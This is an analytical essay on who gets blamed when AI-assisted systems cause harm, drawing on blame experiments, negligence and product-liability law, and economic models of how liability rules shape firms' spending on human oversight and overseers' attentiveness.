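People might blame whoever acted last. To test this, Avery gave 130 new participants a story about bail, the money a defendant must put up to stay out of jail before trial. An adviser recommended $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man, though $5,000 was arguably more usual, and the judge followed the advice. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Researchers later concluded that racial bias might have affected the decision. Half the participants read that the adviser was an AI, and the rest that it was a human expert.

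On a scale from 0 (the judge's fault) to 100 (the adviser's), the average rating was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a person, a difference of about nine points. Participants split the fault almost evenly when the adviser was human, so the judge's acting last does not explain the result. This comparison is more informative than the crash study because the judge acted identically in both versions, but it suggests a much smaller effect.

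Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found similar differences in four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake in processing loans, such as discriminating against applicants, with no sign of which member had caused it. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they had to imagine that they were the human. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, but the difference was in the same direction in all four.

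The two sets of experiments support somewhat different explanations. Avery argues that people look for someone to blame who is capable of moral wrongdoing, and that a machine isn't. Participants in the bail study rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18. They assigned more fault to those they rated higher, but the link was weak, and an AI differs from a human expert in many other ways that might also affect blame.

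In their own experiments, Nyilasy and colleagues found that the extra responsibility was explained by perceived autonomy, not by beliefs about whether an AI has a mind. People thought the AI was less free to choose what it did, so they held its human teammate more responsible. This does not refute Avery, because having a mind is not quite the same as having moral capacity. But if autonomy is the better explanation, people may blame overseers less as they come to see AI systems as more autonomous.

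A single scale running from blaming the human to blaming the machine cannot show whether people blame the human more or the machine less. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked 786 people to rate each party separately in stories where a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup meant to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. The ratings below, out of 100, combine blame with causal responsibility for crashes in which the main driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian and the backup did nothing.

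| Main driver | Backup | Main driver's rating | Backup's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

The human backup received about as much blame with a machine partner as with a human one, but the machine received about ten points less blame when its backup was a human than when it was another machine. In a second experiment, the rating for the car or its maker was 75.6 when the car drove alone and 59.5 when a human was supposed to be supervising it. A human who fails to intervene therefore seems to shield the machine and the company from some of the blame. This is largely consistent with Elish's idea of the crumple zone, although the human was not blamed more for having a machine partner.

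When only one driver made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver. A backup machine that wrongly swerved into a pedestrian received a blame score of 83.9, while the human who had been driving correctly received 19.3. This pattern does little to protect safety drivers, because their job is to correct the machine. As Awad and colleagues point out, when a machine drives and a human supervises, an uncorrected machine error means that both have failed.

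The effect may also be small among the general public. Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, reported two further experiments in which participants read realistic newspaper articles about a crash. Participants rated the human higher than the machine by 17 points in the first experiment, by about 11 points in a further sample of 375 people, and by only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and Levine argue that juries may be too lenient with carmakers and that federal safety rules may be needed instead. A difference of 2.6 points is weak support for that, since the evidence in a real trial could easily outweigh it.

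Press coverage can add to the blame placed on the human. In 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a truck's trailer. Journalists reported that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but Awad and colleagues write that further investigation found no evidence for this. Avery nevertheless states the claim as fact in an article about bias against human operators.

### Less control, similar blame

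If people matched blame to control, they would blame an overseer with less control less. The conference abstract *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes two experiments, with 780 people, that tested this. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system wrongly classed a patient as low priority, and the patient died. Depending on the version, a nurse had to authorise each decision ("in the loop"), intervened only when necessary ("on the loop"), or had no control once the system was running ("out of the loop").

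Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two versions, where the nurse either approved every decision or stepped in when needed, and far less responsible in the third. Regulators and academics treat the difference between those two roles as very important, but these participants did not. A hospital that moved its nurses from the first role to the second could give them less say over each patient without reducing the blame they would face.

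The second experiment also varied whether the system met two conditions for meaningful human control. The system had to respond to the considerations that the people in charge would find morally decisive, and at least one person had to understand its abilities, limits and likely effects. When the system failed these conditions, participants held the hospital's IT staff and board more responsible, but they did not hold the nurse less responsible. Evidence of bad design may therefore lead people to blame others more without blaming the overseer less. In civil trials, jurors often divide fault into percentages, so a larger share for the board would mean a smaller share for someone else. This experiment did not test whose share would shrink.

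Overseers' own sense of responsibility seems to depend on having a choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. The screen showed six actions, but an AI greyed out those it rated unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

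People left with one option felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. People held the developer about as responsible however many options they had, so those who felt less responsible themselves did not shift the responsibility to the developer. The researchers warn that a designer might therefore offer a "pseudo-choice", a second option that is no real alternative, to keep the overseer feeling responsible.

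The drone experiment measured only how overseers judged themselves. An overseer who could do nothing except press "approve" might feel blameless while the public still blamed them. To test this, researchers would need to show outsiders the same emergencies and compare their judgments with the overseers' own.

### People who blame the machine or the company

Some people blame the AI itself, at least until they learn that it cannot legally be at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as an AI agent that deleted a company's data. Participants divided fault between the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to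 divide the fault again.

Without the AI, its share of the blame often did not go entirely to the company that had deployed it. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share moved to the user or the victim. Many of these participants scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, but in 26 judgments the user or the victim gained more than a proportional increase. One participant had first given 15% to the AI, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 10% to the victim. Without the AI, the deployer's share fell to 30%, while the user's rose to 45% and the victim's to 25%. The users in these cases were not employees paid to supervise an AI, so the results apply only loosely to overseers.

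Nguyen and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in all the situations they tested. Valerie Hans found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals. A general hostility to companies could offset the tendency to blame the nearest human, especially in a trial where lawyers have months to describe what the company did.

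Nearly all of these experiments recruited people online, and all of them used invented scenarios. Unlike real jurors, who see the evidence, hear experts from both sides and deliberate, participants did not have to defend a verdict to a group. Avery suspects deliberation would make the bias worse, because groups often move further in the direction they already lean, but accepts that research on juries is inconsistent. Video could also matter a great deal, because reading that a driver "was looking down" probably affects people less than watching it happen just before someone dies.

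### Whether information corrects the bias

Avery also tested a remedy. Eighty people read the bail story with the AI adviser, and half of them also read a passage about research on handoffs. The average score was 38.3 for those who didn't read the passage and 49.4 for those who did, almost an even split between the judge and the AI.

This is encouraging, but besides teaching people about handoffs, the passage told them that the system's design "sets the human up for failure" and that the judge had no way to discover whether the AI was wrong. That wording favours the defence, so a prosecutor would object to a court reading it to a jury. The result was only just statistically significant, with 40 people in each group. Answers varied more among those who had read the passage, and Avery suggests that some of them may have blamed the judge more after learning that people in this position usually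 perform badly.

In a trial, this information would more likely come from an expert witness, whom the other side could question. Avery also proposes having jurors decide what caused the harm before they consider who is liable, an order one judge used in lawsuits over the drug Bendectin. No one has yet tested either approach on a failure of human oversight.

### Why one person's lapse is easier to prove

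Jurors in a criminal trial judge only the people and firms that prosecutors have charged. Prosecutors want cases they can win, so public instincts may influence whom they charge, but the law gives them stronger reasons to charge the overseer.

Suppose a delivery robot hits a child while its remote supervisor is texting. Months earlier, an engineer had made the robot's alarm less sensitive because it kept going off for no reason. A manager had doubled the number of robots each supervisor watched, and a safety officer had approved both changes after tests on quiet streets. Each decision made the accident more likely, but perhaps none was grossly careless by itself. Avery calls this the "problem of many hands", a phrase from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum.

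A prosecutor pursuing the supervisor can concentrate on one person's conduct over a few seconds. Prosecuting the others is harder because the prosecutor generally cannot combine three modest failures and must find one person whose own failure was gross. Prosecuting the company under Arizona's rule on corporate crime is hard for a similar reason, since the case usually depends on what one senior manager did or tolerated.

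The engineer and the manager can also defend their decisions. Arizona's definition of criminal negligence requires an unjustifiable risk, and they can at least argue that fewer false alarms or lower costs justified the risk. Texting is much harder to justify. A phone record and a video may also be enough evidence against the supervisor, while a case against the company could depend on thousands of internal documents and on engineers who can explain them.

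Causation is another difficulty, because the supervisor's lapse happened after the company's decisions. The company can argue that the lapse was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that breaks the legal link between earlier carelessness and the harm. The supervisor cannot make the same argument about the company's decisions, because they came first. Asked whether the driver's behaviour superseded any negligence by the AI, its developers or its parent company, Avery's participants leaned towards yes, with an average of 65.7 on a scale where 50 meant "unsure" and 100 meant "definitely yes".

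Under criminal law, prosecutors could charge the supervisor and the manager together because, as Avery notes, one party's guilt does not absolve the others. But the case against the manager would cost far more to prepare and be easier to lose, and the manager's lawyers would probably spend the trial blaming the supervisor.

American product liability law treats inattention differently. Avery quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, according to which users may be "likely to be inattentive". Under the *Restatement*, a maker should adopt a reasonable design that could remove a risk rather than rely on a warning. The supervisor's texting could therefore be central to the criminal case against the supervisor and, in a civil suit, evidence that the maker should have planned for distraction.

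### Separating fair blame from displaced blame

Some overseers are at fault. A clinician who signs off scans without opening them, or a safety driver who watches television, has chosen not to do the job. A company can design the work sensibly, train its staff and check on them, and still employ someone who ignores the rules. In half of Avery's crash reports, the driver had had plenty of time to recover, so Avery's claim that it "makes little sense" to fault the handicapped human operator after a failed handoff is too sweeping.

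Like Elish's article, the experiments don't independently measure how much blame is fair. They show that people treat the same conduct differently depending on whether the partner is a machine or a human, but this might not be an error, because a human adviser can share responsibility with a judge in a way that software can't. In the bail story, the scale also gave participants no way to blame the company that made the AI.

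After a real accident, investigators could start by asking whether an attentive person would have prevented it. They can measure the time from the first visible sign of danger to the harm and compare it with the time people need to recover after a handoff. If nobody could have reacted quickly enough, the overseer's inattention did not cause the harm, even if it looks bad on video.

If an attentive person could have reacted, investigators still need to find out how many people would have been attentive. They could put other trained overseers through the same shift in a simulator without telling them when the failure would come. If nine in ten miss the failure, the lapse is hard to call gross, whereas blame is much easier to defend if only one in ten does. The simulation would have to include the long uneventful hours, because people who expect a test within ten minutes will watch closely.

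The company's records can help distinguish a careless overseer from a badly designed job. If many overseers broke the same rule and managers seldom checked, the company had good reason to expect the failure. If nearly everyone followed the rule under the same conditions, the individual's choice explains more. If similar failures continue after the company replaces the overseer, the job is probably at fault. A redesign that stops them with the same staff would show that the company could have done more. The evidence may well show that both the overseer and the company were to blame.

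Experimenters could apply the same reasoning by separately varying the overseer's attention and the time available to act. If people blame fairly, they should put almost no blame on an attentive overseer who had no time to act and a lot on a distracted one who had plenty. Avery varied the time but never described the driver's attention, so the results cannot show whether people would excuse a driver who did everything right.

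## How liability rules change what firms spend on oversight

A firm that expects jurors to blame the overseer can expect to pay less of the loss itself. It may then spend less on oversight, unless overseers make it pay for their share, such as by demanding higher wages. Economists developed much of this theory decades ago for pollution and industrial accidents, and have recently begun to adapt it to AI.

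### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose a firm is considering a safeguard that costs c a year. The yearly chance of a serious accident is p1 without the safeguard and p2 with it. An accident causes a loss of L, and the firm bears a share s of that loss, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). If the firm cares only about its own costs, it will buy the safeguard when

s × L × (p1 − p2) > c

The safeguard is worth buying for society whenever L × (p1 − p2) exceeds c. A firm whose share is below 1 will therefore turn down some safeguards that are worth buying for society.

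In a hypothetical case, a company runs delivery robots on public streets and pays one operator to watch them. A serious accident would cause a loss of $10 million. The chance of one is 2% a year with one operator and 0.5% with two, so a second operator would prevent $150,000 of expected harm a year. Hiring that operator costs $90,000 a year and is therefore worth doing. But the company saves only its own share of the $150,000, so it will hire only if it bears more than 60% of the loss. If it bears half, it saves $75,000, which is less than the second operator costs, and it keeps just one.

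The same calculation applies to other safeguards. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that effective oversight also depends on training, well-designed interfaces, enough time and clear responsibilities, most of which cost money.

The firm's share depends on how often accidents lead to claims, as well as on how a jury would divide the fault. If half of all accidents lead to a claim, a firm that pays the full loss in each of those cases has a share of 0.5. *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) similarly shows that a fine equal to the harm is too small if authorities impose it only some of the time. Unclaimed losses probably matter more for diagnostic software than for cars, because a patient may never learn that the software missed something.

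An accident can also cost a firm money beyond what a court awards. Uber lost nine months of testing on public roads after the Tempe crash. In the robot example, a company that bears only 30% of the loss would still hire the second operator if an accident would cost it more than $3 million in lost business. Because firms also spend on oversight to avoid these losses, it is hard to tell from spending alone how much liability influenced it.

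### The argument that it makes no difference who is liable

In theory, the firm's share of liability might not matter, because workers who bear a risk can demand higher pay for it. Suppose the robot company and its operator each bear half of any loss. An operator who works alone faces an expected loss of $100,000 a year and would want that much in extra pay. Hiring a second operator would reduce the expected loss to $25,000, saving the company $75,000 in extra pay and another $75,000 in liability. The total saving of $150,000 equals the full value of the harm prevented, so the company would hire the second operator.

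Segerson and Tietenberg model a firm and the employee who manages its environmental risks. The employee chooses how much care to take, and the firm chooses how much to produce or, on another reading of the same equations, how much to invest in safety. They prove that a fine equal to the damage leads both to make the best choices for society, whether the firm pays it, the employee pays it or they split it. This works because a firm that faces the fine can pay careless employees less, and an employee who faces it can demand more pay from a dangerous firm. Fining both for the full damage would lead to too much precaution.

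*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a model of AI companies. In one case, making the provider of an AI model liable changes nobody's safety investment or profits, because the provider passes the cost on to its business customers through higher access fees. In general, though, adding liability in this model gives companies more reason to invest in safety but also lowers their profits, which limits how much they can invest.

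### Why overseers can't charge for the risk

The neutrality argument holds only if employees can pay what they owe. Suppose the robot operator has only $50,000 that a court could take. The operator's expected loss is then $1,000 a year instead of $100,000, and hiring a second operator would reduce the extra pay by at most $750. The company would save less than $76,000 by spending $90,000, so it would not hire one. If the company did not have to cover what the operator could not pay, the victims would bear almost all of the operator's half.

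Employees also need to know the risk. To ask for the right amount, the operator would have to know how often the robots fail and how much a second person would help. The company may have test data on this, but a new recruit usually won't. Overseers who have never watched a reliable machine for eight hours may also expect to stay alert, and so see little danger of being at fault.

Pay must also respond to the firm's decisions about safety. Segerson and Tietenberg show that if it doesn't, perhaps because the contract is fixed or employees have little bargaining power, penalizing only the employee won't get the firm to invest enough in safety. When Uber removed the second person from its cars, for example, drivers it had already hired could have charged for the extra risk only by renegotiating their pay. Penalizing the firm still works, as long as it can reward employees for taking care. If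 pay reflects neither the employee's care nor the firm's decisions, both need to face penalties.

Prison is a more complicated case because operators cannot insure against serving a sentence. Segerson and Tietenberg note that criminal fines are typically uninsurable too. An operator who understood the risk and had other job offers might demand much higher pay, or refuse to work alone at any wage. Prosecuting overseers could then make firms spend more on safety. But if operators underestimate the risk or badly need the job, the firm pays them almost nothing extra for taking it.

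Criminal negligence requires a gross failure, so an operator who expects to do the job properly has no reason to ask for extra pay to cover the risk of prosecution, even if many people in the same job eventually fall short.

### The case for punishing employees as well

*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives a respectable economic argument for penalties on employees. A firm can do little to a careless employee beyond firing them or suing for their modest savings. The state can take more, because people will borrow from relatives to pay a fine if the alternative is jail.

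In one example, an accident causes $500,000 of harm. Its chance is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care, and taking care costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 in effort. The firm is liable for all the harm but can punish the employee only by withholding a wage of about $32,000. That isn't enough to induce care, because a careful employee is left with $30,000 on average after the cost of effort, and a careless one with $31,030. If the state adds a $100,000 fine on the employee, the firm has to raise the wage slightly, but carelessness now leaves the employee with only $28,000 on average. The employee therefore takes care, and the firm's total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000. A firm could thus welcome penalties on its employees simply because they prevent accidents.

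Polinsky and Shavell recommend making the firm strictly liable, meaning liable whether or not anyone was careless, and penalising employees only for negligence. Employees who are not negligent pay nothing, so the firm's prices reflect the cost of accidents only if the firm pays for all the harm. They warn that if courts sometimes punish careful employees by mistake, people may take excessive precautions or avoid useful work.

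This is hard to apply to oversight, mainly because only the employee's care affects the risk in their model, so the firm can't reduce it by hiring a second operator or improving an alarm. The employee can also take full care with effort valued at $2,000, whereas an overseer may be unable to stay alert however hard they try. If the employee in their example could not take care at all, the $100,000 fine would add $4,000 a year to the firm's wage bill without reducing the risk.

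The rarer accidents are, the harsher a jail sentence must be to make an employee take care. Segerson and Tietenberg calculate the minimum severity when courts impose the sentence only after an accident and only on employees who were careless. The employee's dislike of the sentence must at least equal the effort saved by carelessness divided by the chance of an accident. If staying alert for a year feels as bad to an overseer as losing $3,000, the sentence must feel as bad as losing $150,000 when the chance of an accident is 2%, and $3 million when it is 0.1%.

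Rewards have the same problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers people who can either check an AI's answers or just submit them. If their pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of getting them to make any effort grows without limit as the AI improves. An employer could avoid this by measuring attention directly, for instance by planting errors, but it would have to pay for the tests and for someone to review them.

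### How much of the loss reaches the firm

In civil cases, vicarious liability can keep the firm's share high even when prosecutors charge only the worker. If the robot operator negligently lets a robot hit someone, the firm owes the full damages. Convicting the operator does not reduce them and might make the victim's civil case easier to prove. The firm's share is then close to 1, so it has good reason to hire the second operator, whatever the operator is paid. This may be the most important reason not to assume that prosecuting overseers leads firms to neglect safety.

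Vicarious liability has gaps, however. A firm that buys oversight from independent contractors can end up with a low share of the liability, and the contractors may be too poor to pay. Vicarious liability also depends on finding an employee at fault. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce considers that vicarious liability does not arise for an AI's own failures, because an AI is not a legal person. Vicarious liability is therefore least useful when the operator could not have prevented the harm. If an attentive operator had no time to act, there may be no employee wrongdoing for which the company is liable, and the victim would have to prove that the product was defective or that the company was itself negligent.

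Even strict liability can leave firms bearing too small a share of accident losses. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) considers a collision between two fully autonomous cars in which each passenger loses $25,000. Each manufacturer compensates the passenger in the other car and charges its own customers for the cost. Customers pay $25,000 per accident through these charges and are compensated for their own losses, so an accident costs each of them $25,000, just as it would without liability. Since the total loss is $50,000, they demand too little safety from manufacturers. Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay the damages to the state instead. Each customer would then bear both the charge and their own loss, and so would take the full $50,000 into account.

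This result depends on both parties being customers who injure each other. When a test car kills a pedestrian, as in Tempe, a company that pays for all the harm bears the whole loss. Shavell's model also has no safety drivers. It is still useful because it shows that a rule can make a company pay every victim while the people who choose how much safety to buy face only half the cost.

### When the developer and the deployer are different firms

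A hospital that buys diagnostic software employs the doctor who checks it, but only the developer can fix the software. Both the hospital and the developer can reduce the risk, so both need to bear some of the loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that current rules often fail to do this because they expose the supervisor who approves an AI agent's last step to liability, but not the designer of the faulty memory or retrieval software.

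Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) model this problem in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*. A manufacturer decides how much a system can do without human help. As the system improves, users become less attentive and cause more harm when they have to step in. The figures below come from their invented example and assume the manufacturer sets a price low enough for everyone to buy.

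| System's autonomy | How often the user must step in | Total cost to society | Maker's profit if users pay for harm | Maker's profit if the maker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 60% of the time | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 20% of the time | 39 | 7 | 1 |

In this example, high autonomy is best for society, but the manufacturer chooses it only when it is liable. However, a liable manufacturer can increase its profit from 1 to 2 by raising the price and selling only to the three-quarters of users who understand their own inattention, which leaves everyone else without a safer product. In a version where users can choose to concentrate harder, those who understand their inattention make more effort as their own share of liability rises. Moving all the liability to the manufacturer would therefore weaken their incentive to concentrate.

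De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who can spend resources checking an AI's output. Making the expert liable encourages checking, while making the developer liable encourages investment in accuracy. They find that making the expert liable is worthwhile only if it leads to checking. Once the technology is accurate enough to do without checking, the developer should be liable. Before that point, a more accurate system can make matters worse, because experts may stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. Better human checking can also backfire by reducing the AI's accuracy.

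If complacency prevents people from checking reliably, this model gives little reason to hold them liable. But in the model, the expert decides whether to use the AI. Most employed overseers don't make that choice, so the model fits a doctor in private practice better than a safety driver.

Misplaced trust in the software also strengthens the case for developer liability. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) find that users should bear all the liability if they judge an algorithm's accuracy correctly. If they overestimate it, giving the manufacturer a larger share can help, partly because users may then put more effort into their own judgement. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua find that making the AI's liability for ordinary accidents exceed the actual harm can discourage companies from giving products too much autonomy.

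### Buying proof instead of prevention

So far the firm's share of a loss has been fixed, but a firm may be able to lower it by collecting evidence against the overseer. Suppose the robot company would normally bear 80% of a loss. It could spend $10,000 a year on a camera that records the operator but sounds no alarm. Footage of the operator looking away would cut the company's share to 50%.

| What the company buys | Yearly cost | Company's expected liability | Company's total cost | Expected harm to victims |
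|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $160,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| Second operator | $90,000 | $40,000 | $130,000 | $50,000 |
| Camera | $10,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 | $200,000 |
| Both | $100,000 | $25,000 | $125,000 | $50,000 |

The company does best by buying only the camera, which prevents no accidents in this example. Without the camera, it would have hired the second operator. A real camera might prevent some accidents, since people may pay more attention when they know someone could watch the footage.

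Where vicarious liability applies, this strategy does not protect the firm from the victim's claim, because proving that the employee was negligent makes the employer liable. It is more useful to a separate developer who wants to blame the hospital's doctor, to a firm that relies on contractors, and to any company that fears prosecution. The overseer can have the same effect as the camera. The legal scholar Tschider suggests that humans in the loop may act as "liability shields", which would give a firm a reason to add a person, even one who could prevent very little.

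Developers may have the most control over such evidence because they design the logs. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, calls this "algorithmic defensive design". A developer decides what its system recommends and also shapes the record courts will later use to assign responsibility. A log might store when a doctor clicked "accept" but not how confidently the software presented a wrong answer. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. Courts could reduce the incentive to leave out evidence by presuming that whatever a company failed to record would have counted against it.

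Monitoring can also produce evidence against the firm. Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on a professional firm itself might discourage it from monitoring for misconduct. Under Arizona's rule on corporate crime, for example, if senior managers watch hours of footage and see operators on their phones, prosecutors gain evidence that the managers recklessly tolerated the danger. The company might be safest recording everything and reviewing it only after an accident. Uber seldom watched its cabin footage, which would fit this strategy, though a supervisor gave a more innocent reason.

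### Predictions for staffing, training, cameras and paperwork

If firms behave as the model assumes, different liability rules should lead to visibly different oversight jobs.

| Who bears the loss | Staffing | Training | Cameras | Paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer faces prosecution, and victims seldom sue the firm | One person, even where two are worth the cost | Enough to show that the firm taught the rules | Recording, with little review | Signed warnings and policies |
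| The overseer faces prosecution, and the employer pays all damages | Two people where worth the cost | Practice that reduces errors | Live alerts and regular review | Useful mainly if prosecutors investigate the firm |
| A contractor employs the overseer | Whatever the contract pays for | Left to the contractor | Recording that shows whose fault it was | Clauses that pass losses to the contractor |
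| The firm pays only if it was itself negligent | As many people as courts expect | Whatever courts expect, with records | Review if courts expect it | Proof that the firm met the standard |
| The firm pays for all harm | Two people where worth the cost | Practice that reduces errors | Live alerts and regular review | Little use, except in claims against other firms |

A rule that makes the firm pay only for its own negligence can work well if courts know which precautions to expect. If a court would find the company negligent for running the robots with one operator, the company faces $200,000 of expected liability with one operator and none with two, so it hires the second. But it has no reason to buy a safeguard that courts don't know about, such as a better pedestrian detector.

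These predictions rest mostly on theory. Shimshack and Ward (2002) cite research showing that inspections, and even the threat of them, reduced discharges from Canadian pulp and paper mills in the late 1980s. That supports the assumption that firms respond to enforcement, but it offers little evidence of what they do when a worker may take the blame. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar firms under different liability rules and check whether their cameras warn the overseer or only record.

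Liability also affects spending on oversight only through what managers believe about the risk. Suppose the robot company's managers think the chance of an accident with one operator is 1% a year, when it is really 2%. Even if the company had to pay for all the harm, they would expect a second operator to save it just $50,000, so they would not spend $90,000 to hire one.

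## How personal liability changes the way overseers work

Punishing an overseer probably makes some others pay more attention, which is the usual defence of doing it. But people who fear blame can also protect themselves in ways that don't improve safety, such as ordering unnecessary tests, agreeing with the machine because agreement is easier to defend, or keeping quiet about mistakes. Some may turn the job down. Researchers have measured several of these responses in experiments, court records and hospital bills. The evidence for the rest comes mostly from surveys of what worries people, and people who worry about lawsuits don't necessarily work any differently.

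### Whether accountability improves attention

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes a simple simulated flight. Students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Skitka had told the students that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong.

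Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the other instruments contradicted them. They still did slightly better overall, getting about 89 of 100 responses right compared with 84, because the aid was usually right.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a similar task to test whether accountability reduces these errors. They told some students that they would have to justify one of four things afterwards: their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed or their joystick tracking. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for speed or tracking did not help.

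People seem to focus on whatever they expect to be questioned about. An employer that gives content moderators an hourly quota of posts holds them accountable for speed, and should not expect the quota to improve accuracy. Uber's award to Vasquez had the same flaw, because it did not depend on whether she watched the road.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Looking back at the data, the researchers found that pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of group, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, so the feeling may not have caused the checking. The experiment may also have added little to the accountability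 that professional pilots already feel. Experienced overseers are probably more like these pilots than like students.

People who say that responsibility made them more careful may be wrong. In *Check the box!* (2023), 93 people, mostly students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants for each of two posts. For each post, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. The researchers told one group that the law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it. They warned another group that similar systems make errors. Both groups read that they had to verify the dashboard's ratings.

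Judging by time spent, clicks and pages opened, people who were warned about errors checked the ratings more than a control group did, but people who were told about their responsibility did not. The people told about their responsibility still agreed more strongly that they had checked because they felt responsible, averaging 3.5 on a five-point scale against 2.6 for the control group, so an employer relying on a questionnaire would have concluded that the reminder made them check more.

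Another experiment supports accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the worse aid made more errors, but not among participants whom the researchers had made accountable. However, people using an aid that is wrong four times in ten are often reminded to check it, and most deployed systems are wrong far less often.

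Participants in these experiments had little to lose. Some risked small sums of money, as in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), where participants in one condition lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. Prison is more frightening, but it is also much less likely and further away. The students in Skitka's experiment expected to explain themselves as soon as they finished, whereas a safety driver answers to a prosecutor only if the car fails badly during a lapse, which may never happen in a whole career. A supervisor who reviewed an hour of footage with each driver every week would come much closer to the conditions in which accountability worked.

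*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog et al., 2024) provides some evidence from real work. It compares tennis umpires' calls before and after tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system that can overrule a call in front of the crowd. Umpires made fewer mistakes after its introduction. They also called more balls in, which meant fewer wrong "out" calls but more wrong "in" calls. A wrong "out" call is more embarrassing because it stops a rally that should have continued. The threat of public correction therefore made umpires more accurate, but it also made them favour the less embarrassing error. Umpires watch every ball, however, so the study can't show whether the same threat would keep someone alert through hours in which nothing happens.

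Some of the other obvious ways for employers to improve attention do not work. *Check the box!* cites another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. A second operator may therefore add less safety than firms and regulators expect, particularly if both people watch the same screen. In that experiment, participants did better when the researchers explained automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Simply prompting them to verify it was less effective.

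Overseers also need some real control to feel accountable. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people left with one option felt less responsible and less aware of what was happening. They decided faster. Their decisions were also more accurate, because the AI had removed every wrong option, so the experiment does not show that they became careless. But if the benefit of accountability depends on feeling accountable, as the pilots' results suggest, a company can't expect much benefit from holding accountable an overseer whose only real option is to approve.

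### Tests and overrides that protect the overseer

Suppose diagnostic software marks a faint shadow that a radiologist thinks has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being cancer. A follow-up scan costs $1,000. If the radiologist orders one for every such shadow, each cancer found costs $5 million in scans, and thousands of healthy patients have an anxious week. The patient or an insurer pays for the scans, but the radiologist would face the lawsuit over a missed cancer, so ordering the scan is safer for the radiologist even when it is a bad use of money.

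Doctors call this defensive medicine, and economists have long struggled to measure it because nearly every patient can sue. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studies an exception in the US military's health system. During the study period, active-duty personnel treated at military hospitals could not sue over their care. Family members treated there could, and so could anyone the system sent to a civilian hospital. When the military closed a base hospital, many active-duty patients moved to civilian care and gained the right to sue, for reasons unrelated to their health.

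Frakes and Gruber found what they call suggestive evidence that immunity from suits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. That reduction is enough to matter in a large health system, but it is much smaller than doctors' complaints about lawsuits might suggest. Some harm could have been too rare or too slow for the study to detect.

Military doctors do not pay the damages, because families who sue over treatment at a military hospital sue the federal government. The effect among those patients must come from something else, such as the investigation, the damage to a doctor's reputation or pressure from the hospital. A law that made firms pay for errors instead of overseers might therefore leave some of the defensive behaviour in place.

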